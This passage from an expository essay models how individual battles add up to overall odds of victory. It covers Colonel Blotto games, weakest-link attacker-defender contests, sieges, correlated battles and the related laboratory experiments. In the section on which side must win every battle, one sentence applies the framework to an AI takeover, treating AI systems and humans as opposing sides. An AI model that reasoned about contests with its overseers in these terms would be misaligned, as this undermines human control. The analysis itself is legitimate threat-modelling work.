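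Deng and colleagues trace the discouragement to a property they call exchangeability, which means that only the number of wins and losses matters, not their order, so the advantage from an early victory never fades. They compare this with a contest in which a side must win K battles in a row, so a single defeat wipes out any streak. When K is large, a side that has won its first few battles still has only about an even chance of winning the contest. Both sides keep fighting, and total spending approaches the full value of the prize. The same happens in a tug of war with a large L if the score has a fixed chance of returning to zero after each battle.

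If p were constant, these rules would make little difference to the odds. A side with a two-in-three chance in each battle wins 97% of the time when it needs a lead of five, and 95% of the time when it needs five victories in a row. The rules matter more when effort uses up resources, because they affect whether the side that is behind keeps trying.

Real conflicts can be of either kind. Losses of territory and soldiers are lasting, which makes discouragement more likely. Deng and colleagues' main example of the opposite is technological change, which can give a trailing firm a new chance to overtake the market leader.

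### Different fighters in each battle

Discouragement also disappears if the people who fight one battle don't have to fight the next. Fu, Lu and Pan (2015) studied series between two teams in which a different pair of players fights each battle. Each player exerts effort only in their own battle, but the whole team benefits from victory. Klumpp reports that when the members of each team are alike, the team's chance of winning a battle is the same at every score.

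The best-of-three example shows why. Neither player in the second battle will have to fight in a third, so each cares only about how much a win raises their team's chance of winning the series. That increase is 50 percentage points for both teams. Neither player therefore has a reason to outspend the other, and the odds sharpen just as they do with constant p.

Häfner (2012), in *Clausewitz on Auctions*, applied the same idea to war. The model is a tug of war between two armies, each of which sends one randomly chosen soldier to each battle. Soldiers differ in how much they care about winning the war, and each knows only their own motivation. A soldier's effective effort is their effort multiplied by their army's fighting ability, and the soldier with the higher effective effort always wins the battle. Häfner took this multiplication from Clausewitz, who described an enemy's power of resistance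 as the product of its available means and its strength of will.

Each battle is therefore all-or-nothing, and chance only determines which soldiers meet. Häfner assumes that motivation in each army is spread evenly between zero and some maximum. An army's strength is its ability multiplied by that maximum, and its chance of winning a battle is its share of the two armies' combined strength. This is the lottery form, even though effort decides each battle without randomness. Soldiers on both sides fight hardest when the stronger army is close to losing the war, but both sides' efforts rise in the same proportion, so the odds in each battle stay the same.

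The gambler's-ruin formula then gives the odds for the whole war, which follow the ratio form with an exponent equal to the required lead. If the required lead is three and both armies have the same range of motivation, an army with twice the other's ability wins 89% of wars. Häfner presents this as a reason to use the ratio form in models of war, where economists usually just assume it.

The smooth curve depends on motivation varying independently from soldier to soldier. Häfner defends this assumption by citing research that links soldiers' motivation more to their personal circumstances and those of their unit than to the aims of the war. If morale rose or fell across a whole army at once, the same luck would affect every battle, and fighting more battles would do less to sharpen the odds.

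## Dividing forces among fronts: Colonel Blotto games

When battles happen at the same time, a soldier sent to one front can't fight on another, so each side has to decide how to divide its forces. In 1921 the French mathematician Émile Borel described the first Colonel Blotto game, in which neither side sees how the other has divided its forces and whoever commits more to a front wins it. In one version the player who wins most of the fronts wins the game, while in another each player tries to win as many fronts as possible.

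According to Paarporn and Marden, Borel worked out the best play for equal budgets and three fronts several years before John von Neumann proved the general theorem behind such solutions. In a 1950 research memorandum for the US Air Force, Gross and Wagner solved the game for unequal budgets and two fronts, and called one of the players Colonel Blotto. The game with unequal budgets and three or more fronts remained unsolved for another half century.

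### The cost of being predictable

Suppose a side with a budget of 2 spreads it evenly over 101 all-or-nothing fronts, putting about 0.0198 on each. Beating it on 51 fronts takes about 1.01. An opponent that knows or guesses the division is even can therefore give up 50 fronts and be certain of winning the majority with little more than half the budget.

Any other fixed division is worse, because the opponent would attack the 51 most weakly held fronts, and those would have a smaller share of the forces than the 51/101 they have under an even division. For n fronts, a side that always divides its forces in the same way is safe only if its power is at least 2n/(n+1) times its opponent's. That ratio is 1.5 for three fronts and almost 2 for 101. With a smaller advantage, a side has to vary its division at random so that its opponent can't anticipate it.

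### When the larger force always wins the front

Roberson (2006), in *The Colonel Blotto game*, found the best random divisions of forces among n equally valuable fronts, where n is at least three and each side wants to win as many fronts as possible. The stronger side has a budget of A and the weaker side has a budget of B. The stronger side's force on any one front is equally likely to be any amount between zero and 2A/n, so it averages A/n. The weaker side abandons each front with probability 1 − B/A, and otherwise picks an amount from the same range.

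Where the weaker side does fight, both sides draw their forces from the same range, so it wins half the time. It fights on a fraction B/A of the fronts, so on average it wins B/(2A) of all the fronts. With half its opponent's budget, it wins a quarter of them.

Against the stronger side's random division, each unit of force the weaker side sends to a front adds the same chance of winning there, up to 2A/n units per front. The weaker side would therefore win just as many fronts on average if it covered all of them, but it abandons some so that the stronger side can't exploit thin coverage. If it covered every front with random amounts between zero and 2B/n, an opponent 1.5 times as strong could spread its forces evenly and win 75% of the fronts instead of 67%.

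The hard part of the proof was showing that each side can draw such amounts for all n fronts and still have them add up to its budget every time. Roberson (2010) specifies in *Errata* that the solution holds when B/A is strictly greater than 2/n. With 101 fronts, this means the weaker side has more than about 2% of its opponent's budget. Kovenock and Roberson call the weaker side's strategy "guerrilla warfare" and the stronger side's "stochastic complete coverage". A side with more than n times its opponent's budget can outmatch the opponent's whole force on every front.

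The side with more force at a front wins it, however small the difference, but the share of fronts a side can expect to win changes smoothly with its total budget. A side with a 10% larger budget can expect to win 54.5% of the fronts, close to its chance of winning a single battle when r is 2. The fighting involves no luck, so all the uncertainty comes from not knowing where the enemy has put its forces.

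### Lottery fronts and the majority rule

In 1958 Friedman solved the same problem for fronts that follow the lottery form. Kovenock and Roberson report that both sides then divide their budgets in proportion to the value of each front, or evenly if all fronts are worth the same. The weaker side wins an average share of B/(A+B). Duffy and Matros (2015), in *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, showed that this is the only equilibrium and extended it to any number of players. Secrecy doesn't help here, because a side that knows its opponent will divide its forces this way still can't do better than to use the same proportions.

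The table shows the stronger side's average share of the fronts under both solutions. For comparison, it gives that side's chance of winning a majority of 101 lottery fronts when both sides spread their forces evenly.

| Power ratio | Share of all-or-nothing fronts | Share of lottery fronts | Chance of winning most of 101 lottery fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 54.5% | 52% | 68% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 67% | 60% | 98% |
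| 2 to 1 | 75% | 67% | 99.97% |

The number of fronts doesn't change either side's share, even when every front is all-or-nothing. As with any set of battles, the odds sharpen only when the side that wins most of the fronts takes the whole prize.

The majority rule also sharpens the odds when fronts are all-or-nothing, as long as the stronger side divides its forces unpredictably. Suppose a side 1.5 times as strong as its opponent draws a random number between zero and one for each of 101 fronts and divides its budget in proportion to those numbers. The opponent can expect to win only about a third of the fronts, however it divides its own forces. Because the draws are nearly independent, the number it wins is rarely far from a third, and its chance of winning the 51 needed for a majority is less than one in a thousand. If the stronger side had instead divided its budget evenly and the opponent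 had guessed this, the opponent would have been certain to win.

Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019), in *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games*, proved that simple random divisions of this general kind are close to optimal when there are many fronts and each side tries to maximize the total value of the fronts it wins. They studied these divisions because the exact solution is unknown for many combinations of budgets and values.

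### Can the weaker side rescue itself by concentrating?

A side that needs only a majority of the fronts can ignore nearly half of them and fight harder on the rest, but doing so can lower its chance of winning. Suppose there are three lottery fronts, and the stronger side has twice the weaker side's budget and spreads its forces evenly. If the weaker side also spreads evenly, it has a one-in-three chance on each front and a 26% chance of winning at least two. If it concentrates on two fronts, its chance on each rises to 43%, but it must win both, and its chance of that is only 18%. If the stronger side anticipates this and abandons the same front, the weaker side's chance of winning both falls to 11%.

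Concentration does even more harm when there are more fronts. A side with half its opponent's budget has about a 0.03% chance of winning most of 101 lottery fronts if it spreads its forces evenly, and about a 0.0001% chance if it fights on only 75 of them.

To see why, take any two fronts on which the opponent has one unit each, and suppose a side puts a on the first and b on the second. Its chance of winning both is ab/(1 + a + b + ab), and its chance of losing both is 1/(1 + a + b + ab). If a + b stays the same but the two amounts become more equal, ab rises, so the side becomes more likely to win both fronts and less likely to lose both. Under majority rule, neither change can hurt the side, whatever happens on the other fronts. A side facing an even spread can therefore keep improving its odds by evening out its own forces, two fronts at a time, until it too has an even spread. Fan and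 colleagues prove that the same is true for any r up to 1.

When r is greater than 1, this does not always hold, because a small force on a front achieves very little. The next table shows the weaker side's chance of winning two of three fronts against an opponent who spreads its forces evenly.

| Type of front | 2:1 disadvantage, even spread | 2:1 disadvantage, two fronts only | 1.4:1 disadvantage, even spread | 1.4:1 disadvantage, two fronts only |
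|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (r = 1) | 26% | 18% | 38% | 27% |
| r = 2 | 10% | 13% | 27% | 29% |
| r = 4 | 1% | 6% | 11% | 32% |
| All-or-nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Concentration is slightly better than an even spread when r is 2, and much better when r is 4. With all-or-nothing fronts, it turns certain defeat into certain victory at a 1.4:1 disadvantage, but it doesn't help at 2:1, where half of the weaker side's budget is less than a third of the stronger side's. These figures assume that the stronger side spreads its forces evenly. If it expects its opponent to concentrate, it can vary its own division too, and much of the weaker side's gain disappears.

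### Unequal budgets under majority rule

Most exact solutions assume that each side wants to win as many fronts as possible. Even then, Vu and colleagues describe the game as generally unsolved when the fronts differ in value and the sides differ in budget. One exception is when there are enough fronts of each value (three, according to Kovenock and Roberson). *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) studies unequal forces that come in whole units, which is closer to dividing an army into battalions, but the score is still the number of fronts won minus the number lost.

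In 2010, Kovenock and Roberson called the problem of how to win a majority of all-or-nothing fronts "largely an open question". The case of three fronts and equal budgets is easy. Neither side can outspend the other on all three, so each wins one or two, and the strategy that wins the most fronts on average is also the most likely to win a majority. With unequal budgets, the stronger side might win all three, but the third win is worth nothing under majority rule, so winning the most fronts on average and being most likely to win a majority can require different strategies.

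Kovenock and Roberson credit Weinstein with finding upper and lower limits on what each side can achieve in this unequal game. That work later appeared as *Two Notes on the Blotto Game* (2012), which also suggests using a slight difference in budgets to choose among the many equilibria of the equal game. With three fronts, the outcome is uncertain only over a narrow range of budget ratios, because a side with at least 1.5 times its opponent's budget can guarantee victory by spreading its forces evenly.

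More is known about lottery fronts. Duffy and Matros showed that if the majority game has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises, it is the only one, and both sides divide their budgets in the same proportions, however unequal the budgets are. They proved that such an equilibrium exists for three fronts when neither budget is more than three times the other, and for four fronts when the ratio is below 11:9. When all fronts are equally valuable, an even spread is the best reply to an even spread, by the argument about pairs of fronts. Both sides spreading evenly is therefore an equilibrium for any odd number of lottery fronts and any two budgets.

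Unlike in the model of Fan and colleagues, the weaker side in a Colonel Blotto game has no reason to give up, because its budget is fixed and unused forces are worthless.

Fronts of different value are harder to analyse. With equal budgets, each front should receive a share equal to its Banzhaf power index, which measures how often that front would decide the contest if every combination of victories on the other fronts were equally likely. Suppose one front is worth 3 points and four are worth 1 each, so that a side can win with the large front and any small one, or with all four small ones. The large front has 43% of the points but should receive 64% of each budget. With unequal budgets, the proportions also depend on how unequal they are. In the example, Duffy and Matros's formula gives the large front 62% when one side has twice the other's budget. Duffy and Matros had no general proof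 that an equilibrium exists for five or more fronts of different value. None of these results covers contests for a majority of fronts where r is above 1 but the fronts are not all-or-nothing, a range in which concentrating forces can be advantageous.

### Blotto games in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that people learn the broad features of these solutions fairly quickly. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), players with unequal budgets tried to win as many fronts as possible. When the larger force was certain to win a front, weaker players abandoned some fronts at random and stronger players covered them all, as Roberson's solution predicts. When a larger force only improved the odds of winning a front, both weaker and stronger players divided their resources evenly among the fronts.

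Duffy and Matros (2017), in *Stochastic Asymmetric Blotto Games*, tested whether people respond to the majority rule itself. They had 144 students at the University of Pittsburgh divide 120 tokens among four prizes, each of which followed the lottery form. Opponents had equal budgets and changed at random each round. Everyone played 20 rounds in which earnings depended on the total value of the prizes won, and 20 in which whoever won most of the value took everything. Half the students saw one set of prize values and half saw another. The table gives the average number of tokens students put on each prize.

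| Prize value | Majority rule, predicted | Majority rule, actual | Total value, predicted | Total value, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set: 35 | 40 | 34.7 | 42 | 44.6 |
| 30 | 40 | 45.1 | 36 | 39.7 |
| 25 | 40 | 35.9 | 30 | 27.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.3 | 12 | 8.0 |
| Second set: 45 | 60 | 58.9 | 54 | 60.1 |
| 25 | 20 | 22.7 | 30 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 19.4 | 24 | 19.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 18.9 | 12 | 9.0 |

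The results for the prize worth 10 are the most informative. In the first set, any two of the three larger prizes make a majority, so the prize worth 10 can never affect the result. In the second set, a player needs either the largest prize and one other, or all three of the others, so the prize worth 10 matters as much as the one worth 25. Under majority rule, students put an average of 4 tokens on it in the first set and 19 in the second. Their average divisions often differed from the predictions by more than chance would explain, but the predicted division was still the best reply to how they played.

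Contests with all-or-nothing fronts are harder to play well because players must be unpredictable. In *Majoritarian Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields*, Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues (2013) had 148 students at the University of Nottingham play in fixed pairs for 45 rounds. Each player had 120 tokens, and whoever won more points in a round earned 50 pence. Some pairs played with three equal fronts. Others had one front worth 2 points and three worth 1, or one worth 3 and four worth 1.

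In theory, players should nearly always put tokens on more fronts than they need to win. For instance, if an opponent puts 60 tokens on each of two fronts chosen at random out of three, a division of 61, 58 and 1 wins two thirds of the time. The 61 tokens always win the first front, and the player wins another whenever the opponent leaves the second or third empty. With three equal fronts, players should concentrate on two about 7% of the time, but students did so 42% of the time. In the larger games, students concentrated on the minimum number of fronts needed to win in about 30% of rounds, where theory predicts less than 10%. They did this less often with practice.

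Students also put less on the most valuable front than theory predicts. With four fronts they gave it 42% of their tokens, close to its 40% share of the points, while the equilibrium was 50%. With five fronts they gave it 49%, while its share of the points was 43% and the equilibrium was 58%.

Montero and colleagues then looked for the single division that would have done best against all the divisions the students played. With equal budgets, it would have won about two thirds of the time in each of the three games. Being predictable therefore put the students at about the same disadvantage as facing an opponent with twice their resources in a single lottery battle. Players who changed their divisions more from one round to the next won more often.

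### Campaign spending across US states

A US presidential election resembles a majority Blotto game because two candidates divide their money and time among the states and need a majority of the 538 electoral votes. Spending more in a state does not guarantee winning it. Duffy and Matros give the example of Florida in 2012, where Mitt Romney and his allies spent $81.3 million and Barack Obama and his allies spent $69.3 million, but Obama won.

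In an influential model from 1974, candidates should divide their resources in proportion to each state's electoral votes raised to the power 3/2, so that a state with four times the votes gets eight times the money. *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting* (Valles and Beaglehole, 2024) tested this rule with simulated candidates who played each other repeatedly and gradually shifted towards divisions that would have done well in earlier rounds. In a small example with randomly chosen state values, the candidates' average spending ended up closer to being proportional to those values than to following the 3/2 rule, even when the simulation started from thousands of rounds of the 3/2 rule.

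They also calculated the best replies to the Democratic and Republican campaigns' actual allocations of resources in 2008 and 2020. These replies concentrated on some states and gave up the chance of winning others, which fits the pattern for fronts with r above 1. In the model, each undecided voter follows the lottery form, choosing a candidate with probability equal to that candidate's share of the spending in the state, and the state goes to whoever wins most of those voters. Each state is therefore itself a majority contest, and with 101 undecided voters it would already have an effective exponent of 8.

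The simulated candidates maximised their average number of electoral votes rather than their chance of winning a majority, so the results don't directly show how to win the presidency. The best replies to past campaigns also assume that the other party would not have changed its spending in response.

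## Contests where one side must win every battle

Under majority rule, a side can lose nearly half of the battles and still win the contest. A government trying to prevent terrorist attacks may have to stop every one. After an IRA bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the group said its opponents would have to be lucky every time, while the IRA had to be lucky only once. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012) quote this statement in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* as an example of a conflict in which one side has to win every battle.

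Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) named two rules that apply to such contests, though the paper is about goods that a whole community shares. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the outcome for everyone. For example, if each resident of a round island builds the dike along their own stretch of coast, the lowest dike sets the level of protection for the whole island. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets the outcome, as when any one person's success would win a prize for the whole community. A side that must win every battle faces the weakest-link rule, because a single defeat loses the contest.

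### How far the threshold moves

If a side wins each of n battles with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of winning them all is p^n, and its chance of winning at least one is 1 − (1−p)^n. A side with a 2:1 advantage in each of ten lottery battles has a 1.7% chance of winning the contest if it must win all ten, and a 99.998% chance if it needs to win only one.

For even odds of winning every battle, p^n must equal 1/2, so p must be 2^(−1/n). With ten battles that is 93.3%, which takes a power ratio of about 14:1 under the lottery form. The general formula for the ratio is

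power ratio for even odds = 1 / (2^(1/n) − 1) ≈ 1.44n

The approximation holds for large n because 2^(1/n) − 1 is then close to (ln 2)/n. The threshold is much lower when battles are more decisive, because the ratio needed becomes the r-th root of this one. With ten battles and r = 4, a side needs only 1.9 times its opponent's power.

### Why the curve barely steepens

When a side must win everything, a battle is pivotal only if that side wins all the others, which has probability p^(n−1). The slope of the aggregate odds with respect to p is therefore n·p^(n−1). Multiplying by r·p·(1−p), the rate at which p rises with the logarithm of the power ratio, gives r·n·p^n·(1−p). At even odds p^n is 1/2, and the effective exponent is four times the slope:

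effective exponent = 2r × n(1−p) = 2rn(1 − 2^(−1/n)) < 2r ln 2 ≈ 1.39r

The bound follows because 1 − 2^(−1/n) is always less than (ln 2)/n. The table gives values for lottery battles.

| Battles, all of which a side must win | Chance at 2:1 | Power ratio for even odds | Effective exponent | Power ratio for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 44% | 2.4 | 1.17 | 18 |
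| 3 | 30% | 3.8 | 1.24 | 28 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 14 | 1.34 | 94 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 144 | 1.38 | 949 |

The term n(1−p) is the expected number of defeats for the side that must win every battle. If each side is equally likely to win the contest, this number is 0.5 for one battle and stays below 0.7 however many battles there are. The side wins only if it has no defeats at all, and luck affects that about as much with a hundred battles as with three. In a long contest decided by majority, each side wins dozens of battles, so good and bad luck mostly cancel.

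With many lottery battles, doubling the power of the side that must win them all roughly halves its expected defeats, so its chance of winning the contest becomes the square root of what it was. Starting from even odds, the chance rises to 71%, not much more than the 67% that doubling gives in a single lottery battle. Halving the side's power squares its chance, so successive halvings reduce it from 50% to 25%, 6% and 0.4%. A side well below the threshold is therefore much worse off than the low effective exponent suggests.

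### Rules in between

More generally, a side may need to win k of the n battles, in which case its opponent needs to win n − k + 1. The side's chance of winning the contest is the binomial sum used for majority rule, but starting from k victories instead of a bare majority. The results for ten lottery battles are below.

| Victories needed out of 10 | Chance at 2:1 | Power ratio for even odds | Effective exponent |
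|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.998% | 0.07 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 79% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 30% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 10% | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 14 | 1.34 |

If a side can lose one battle and still win the contest, the ratio it needs for even odds falls from 14 to about 5 with ten battles, and from 144 to 59 with a hundred.

The curve does become steep if the required share of victories, s = k/n, stays fixed below 100% as the number of battles grows. A battle is pivotal when the side wins exactly k − 1 of the others. At even odds p is close to s, and the normal approximation puts the pivotal probability at about 1/√(2πns(1−s)). Multiplying it by n and by 4r·s(1−s) gives

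effective exponent ≈ r√(8ns(1−s)/π)

When s is one half, this is the majority formula, r√(2n/π). A side that must win 90 of 100 lottery battles faces an effective exponent of about 4.9, and one that must win 900 of 1,000 faces about 15. As the number of battles grows, the ratio needed for even odds settles near s/(1−s), which is 9:1 for a side that must win 90% of them. A side that must win all 1,000 would need a ratio of about 1,440:1 and would face an effective exponent of no more than 1.39.

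### Attacking everywhere or only once

These calculations take power as given, but attackers and defenders also choose how much to spend and where. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models an attacker and a defender who spend money on several simultaneous lottery battles. The defender must hold every target to win a prize, while the attacker wins a prize by taking any one of them. Neither side gets its spending back.

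In equilibrium the attacker strikes every target with equal force, even though one success is enough to win. Suppose the defender has one unit on each target and the attacker has one unit in total. Sending it all to one target gives the attacker a 50% chance of success. Splitting it between two targets raises the chance of taking at least one to 56%, and splitting it among ten raises it to 61%. Spreading always helps because the first bit of force on a lottery target adds the most to the chance of taking it.

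Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, proved that this equilibrium is the only one and gave formulas for it. With n targets, if the defender's prize is worth at least n − 1 times the attacker's, the ratio of their spending on each target equals the ratio of their prizes. With four targets and a prize five times the attacker's, the defender wins each battle with probability 5/6 and holds all four targets 48% of the time.

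If the prize is worth less than that, the defender sometimes surrenders by spending nothing. When it does fight, it outspends the attacker by n − 1 to one on every target, and its spending equals its expected winnings. With 21 targets and the same five-to-one prizes, it fights a quarter of the time and holds every target about 9% of the time overall. Clark and Konrad found that with enough targets, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if it has a built-in advantage on each one.

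In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2017) found the opposite pattern of attack when battles are all-or-nothing. In every equilibrium, the attacker strikes at most one target, choosing both the target and the amount of force at random. The defender either defends every target, with a random amount of force at each, or defends none.

This is because of how the defender randomises. An earlier version of the paper, *Terrorism and the Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, describes an equilibrium in which the defender draws one random amount and puts that amount on every target. An attacker who sends 20 units to one target wins if the draw is below 20. Sending another 20 to a second target would succeed in the same cases, so it would use more units without raising the chance of winning. Under the lottery form, each extra target gives the attacker a separate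 chance to win.

In the all-or-nothing version, the threshold still rises with the number of targets. With n targets, the sides have even odds when the defender's prize is worth n times the attacker's. But if we measure steepness against the ratio of the prizes instead of the ratio of power, the equilibrium strategies imply an effective exponent of 2 for any number of targets.

Backups make the defender's task easier. If an attacker must destroy all m units of a component to disable it, Kovenock and Roberson's formula counts that component as only 1/m of a target. Ten essential components with one spare each therefore count as five targets, and the defender has even odds if its prize is worth only five times the attacker's.

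Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested both versions on 96 students at Purdue University, using four targets. The defender's prize was 200 tokens, and the attacker's was 40 or 80.

| Type of battle and attacker's prize | Attacker wins, predicted | Attacker wins, actual | Attacks on at most one target, predicted | Attacks on at most one target, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 52% | 51% | 0% | 54% |
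| Lottery, 80 | 74% | 68% | 0% | 51% |
| All-or-nothing, 40 | 40% | 33% | 100% | 89% |
| All-or-nothing, 80 | 69% | 68% | 100% | 81% |

Attackers in the lottery version struck all four targets in less than a third of rounds. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally concentrate on the number of victories they need. If so, this habit may explain the students' behaviour in the all-or-nothing version better than the theory's reasoning does. The habit seems to have cost them little. Across all attackers, those who struck one target and those who struck all four earned nearly the same, though among attackers who did not overspend drastically, those who struck all four earned more.

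### Sieges

*A Note on a Comparison of Simultaneous and Sequential Colonel Blotto Games* (2012) objects that the simultaneous contest Clark and Konrad analysed would not take place if the attacker could choose the timing. In its model, the attacker prefers to strike targets in sequence, which lets it stop spending resources after the first success.

*Fight or Flight?* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2012) studies the "game of siege," a sequence of battles between an attacker and a defender. The attacker wins the game by winning any one battle, so the defender must win them all. Both sides see the result of each battle before spending on the next.

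The prediction comes from working backward. Suppose there are three battles, and winning the contest is worth 150 to the defender and 50 to the attacker. In the last battle the defender is fighting for 150, but competition with an attacker who values victory at 50 reduces its expected gain to 100. It is therefore fighting for 100 in the second battle and, by the same reasoning, for 50 in the first. Each additional battle lowers the value of winning the first by another 50. With four battles, or with three battles and a defender's prize of 100, winning the first battle is worth nothing to the defender, so it should surrender immediately.

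Another 96 students, at Chapman University, each played one version 20 times.

| Battles | Defender's prize | Defender wins, predicted | Defender wins, actual | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 31% | 41% | −6.7 |
| 3 | 100 | 0% | 29% | −7.5 |
| 4 | 150 | 0% | 27% | −17.4 |

As predicted, defenders did worse when they had more battles to survive or a smaller prize. But they spent something in more than 95% of the opening battles where, in theory, they should have given up, and they lost money on average in all three versions. In the four-battle version, defenders won between 63% and 79% of the battles at each stage, yet they survived all four only 27% of the time.

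Defenders also spent more as the end approached. In the three-battle version with the larger prize, their average spending rose from 27 to 33 to 39, where theory predicts a constant 25. Deck and Sheremeta report that attackers also fought harder towards the end, but the averages show this less clearly. In the same version, attackers spent 18, then 13, then 17. Many attackers saved their effort for one big assault. In nearly half of the longer contests, the largest attack was at least ten times the size of the next largest.

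### Who has to win everything

Converting a power ratio into odds of victory requires knowing which side has to win every battle. In these models it is the defender, but it could just as easily be the attacker, and Kovenock and Roberson point out that their results still hold if the two sides swap roles. A planner who must complete ten steps and a defender who must stop ten possible breaches both succeed with probability p^10, if their chance of success at each one is p, independent of the others. In an AI takeover, either the AI systems or their human opponents could be the side that has to win every battle.

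A conflict can also combine the two rules. Suppose a burglar has to get past a fence, an alarm, a guard and a safe, with an even chance at each. The burglar has about a 6% chance of robbing any one house. If the burglar can try ten such houses and a failed attempt has no consequences, the chance of robbing at least one is 48%. If the first failure leads to arrest, that chance stays at 6%.

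## When battles share their luck or differ in importance

The burglar's 48% chance over ten houses holds only if each attempt is independent of the others. If all ten houses have the same defences, so that a method that fails at one would fail at all of them, ten attempts are no better than one and the chance stays at 6%. Battles can be linked in the same way. A storm can ground one side's aircraft on every front, and a broken code, a new weapon or a flaw in software that every unit uses can change the odds in every battle at once.

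Suppose all the battles in a war are fought in the same season, which has a two-in-three chance of being dry. One side wins each battle with probability 0.6 if the season is dry and 0.4 if it is wet, so on average it wins 53% of its battles. If the battles were independent, that side would almost certainly win most of 10,001 battles, and with them the war. But a dry season makes victory almost certain and a wet one makes defeat almost certain, so its chance of winning the war is about 67%, the chance of a dry season. Fighting more battles doesn't average out the weather, because it is the same for all of them.

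### Counting correlated battles

The usual measure of shared luck is the pairwise correlation, ρ. It is 0 when the result of one battle gives no information about the result of another, and 1 when the same side always wins both.

Count a victory as 1 and a defeat as 0. Each result then has a variance of p(1−p), and each pair of results has a covariance of ρp(1−p). The share of battles that a side wins is the sum of n results divided by n. Its variance is therefore the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances, divided by n²:

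variance of the share = [p(1−p)/n] × [1 + (n−1)ρ]

When the battles are independent, the second bracket equals 1. A positive correlation widens the spread to what a smaller number of independent battles would give, and that number is

effective number of battles = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

However large n becomes, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Actual battles | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 |
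|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| 101 | 51 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| 1,001 | 91 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10 | 4 |

When ρ is 0.1, increasing the number of battles from 101 to 1,001 adds less than one effective battle. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that estimates have a similar limit, because sources with related errors provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

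Even a small correlation between battles can matter when the stronger side has only a slight advantage. In the weather example, ρ is only about 0.036, but that limits the effective number of battles to 28, far too few for a side that wins 53% of its battles to be sure of victory.

If ρ varies from pair to pair, the formula uses the average, so the effective number depends on how many battles share the same luck. Suppose 1,000 battles are split into 200 theatres of five, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each theatre and none between them. The effective number is 333, and it keeps growing as theatres are added. Correlation can also be negative, for example when a commander has one reserve and sending it to one front weakens another. The effective number is then larger than the actual number.

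### The same correlation, different odds

The effective number of battles measures how widely results spread, but the exact odds of victory also depend on how the battles come to share their luck.

The beta-binomial is one convenient model. Before the war, chance sets V, one side's probability of winning each battle, which is the same for every battle. V follows a beta distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Before V is set, the side's chance of winning any one battle is the average of V, α/(α+β), and the correlation between battles is 1/(α+β+1). As the number of battles grows without limit, the share the side wins approaches V, so it wins the war if V is above one half.

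A side with a 2:1 advantage in lottery battles has a p of 2/3. If ρ is 0.25, then α is 2 and β is 1, so the density of V is 2v. Three quarters of the area under this density lies above one half, so the side wins 75% of wars. The same method gives the other rows below.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance of victory at 2:1, unlimited fronts | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | unlimited |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 8.0 |
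| 0.1 | 86% | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 67% | 1 |

When ρ is 0.1, the stronger side's odds of winning a war with unlimited fronts are about the same as in a war of nine independent battles. If ρ rises to 1, the war becomes a single-draw contest, with the same odds as one battle.

*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) shows how people who copy one another can produce this distribution. In its model, a few voters never change their minds, while the others repeatedly adopt the opinion of someone picked at random. If six fixed voters support one option and three support the other, a majority of the other voters ends up favouring the first option about 86% of the time, even if there are a million of them. The paper also proves that, in a very large group, the better-supported option is always more likely to win the majority than to win any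 single vote, so in this model a correlation below 1 weakens the sharpening but never removes it.

Another model gives quite different odds for the same correlation. In this model, each voter follows a shared opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently, and the leader is as likely to be right as anyone else. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) showed that the correlation between votes is then π². In a war, the leader could be a single event, such as the breaking of a code, that settles a fraction π of the battles.

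When p is 2/3 and ρ is 0.1, π is about 0.32. If the shared event goes against the stronger side, that side wins only 46% of the battles, so with unlimited fronts it loses the war. Overall, it wins 67% of wars, compared with 86% in the beta-binomial model. If ρ is just below 1/16, the stronger side wins slightly more than half of the battles even when the event goes against it, so it always wins the war. Raising the correlation from 0.06 to 0.07 therefore reduces its chance of winning the war from 100% to 67%.

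### Condorcet's theorem without independence

Jury theorists faced the same problem with voters who share evidence. In 1992 Krishna Ladha showed that Condorcet's conclusions can hold if the votes are only weakly correlated. Ladha's conditions combine the voters' average ability with the overall dependence among their votes. When these conditions are met, the majority is more likely to be right than the average voter. Ladha also found that negative correlation between groups can make a majority more accurate, even if some of its members are poorly informed. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews this work and what followed.

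Adding voters may not make the majority almost certain to be right if they share sources of information. Boland and colleagues showed in 1989 that one highly influential source can limit the majority's accuracy, however large the electorate. Dietrich and List reached a similar conclusion in 2004 for voters who all rely on a few imperfect sources. In the extreme case, adding voters only makes the majority more likely to match what the source indicates.

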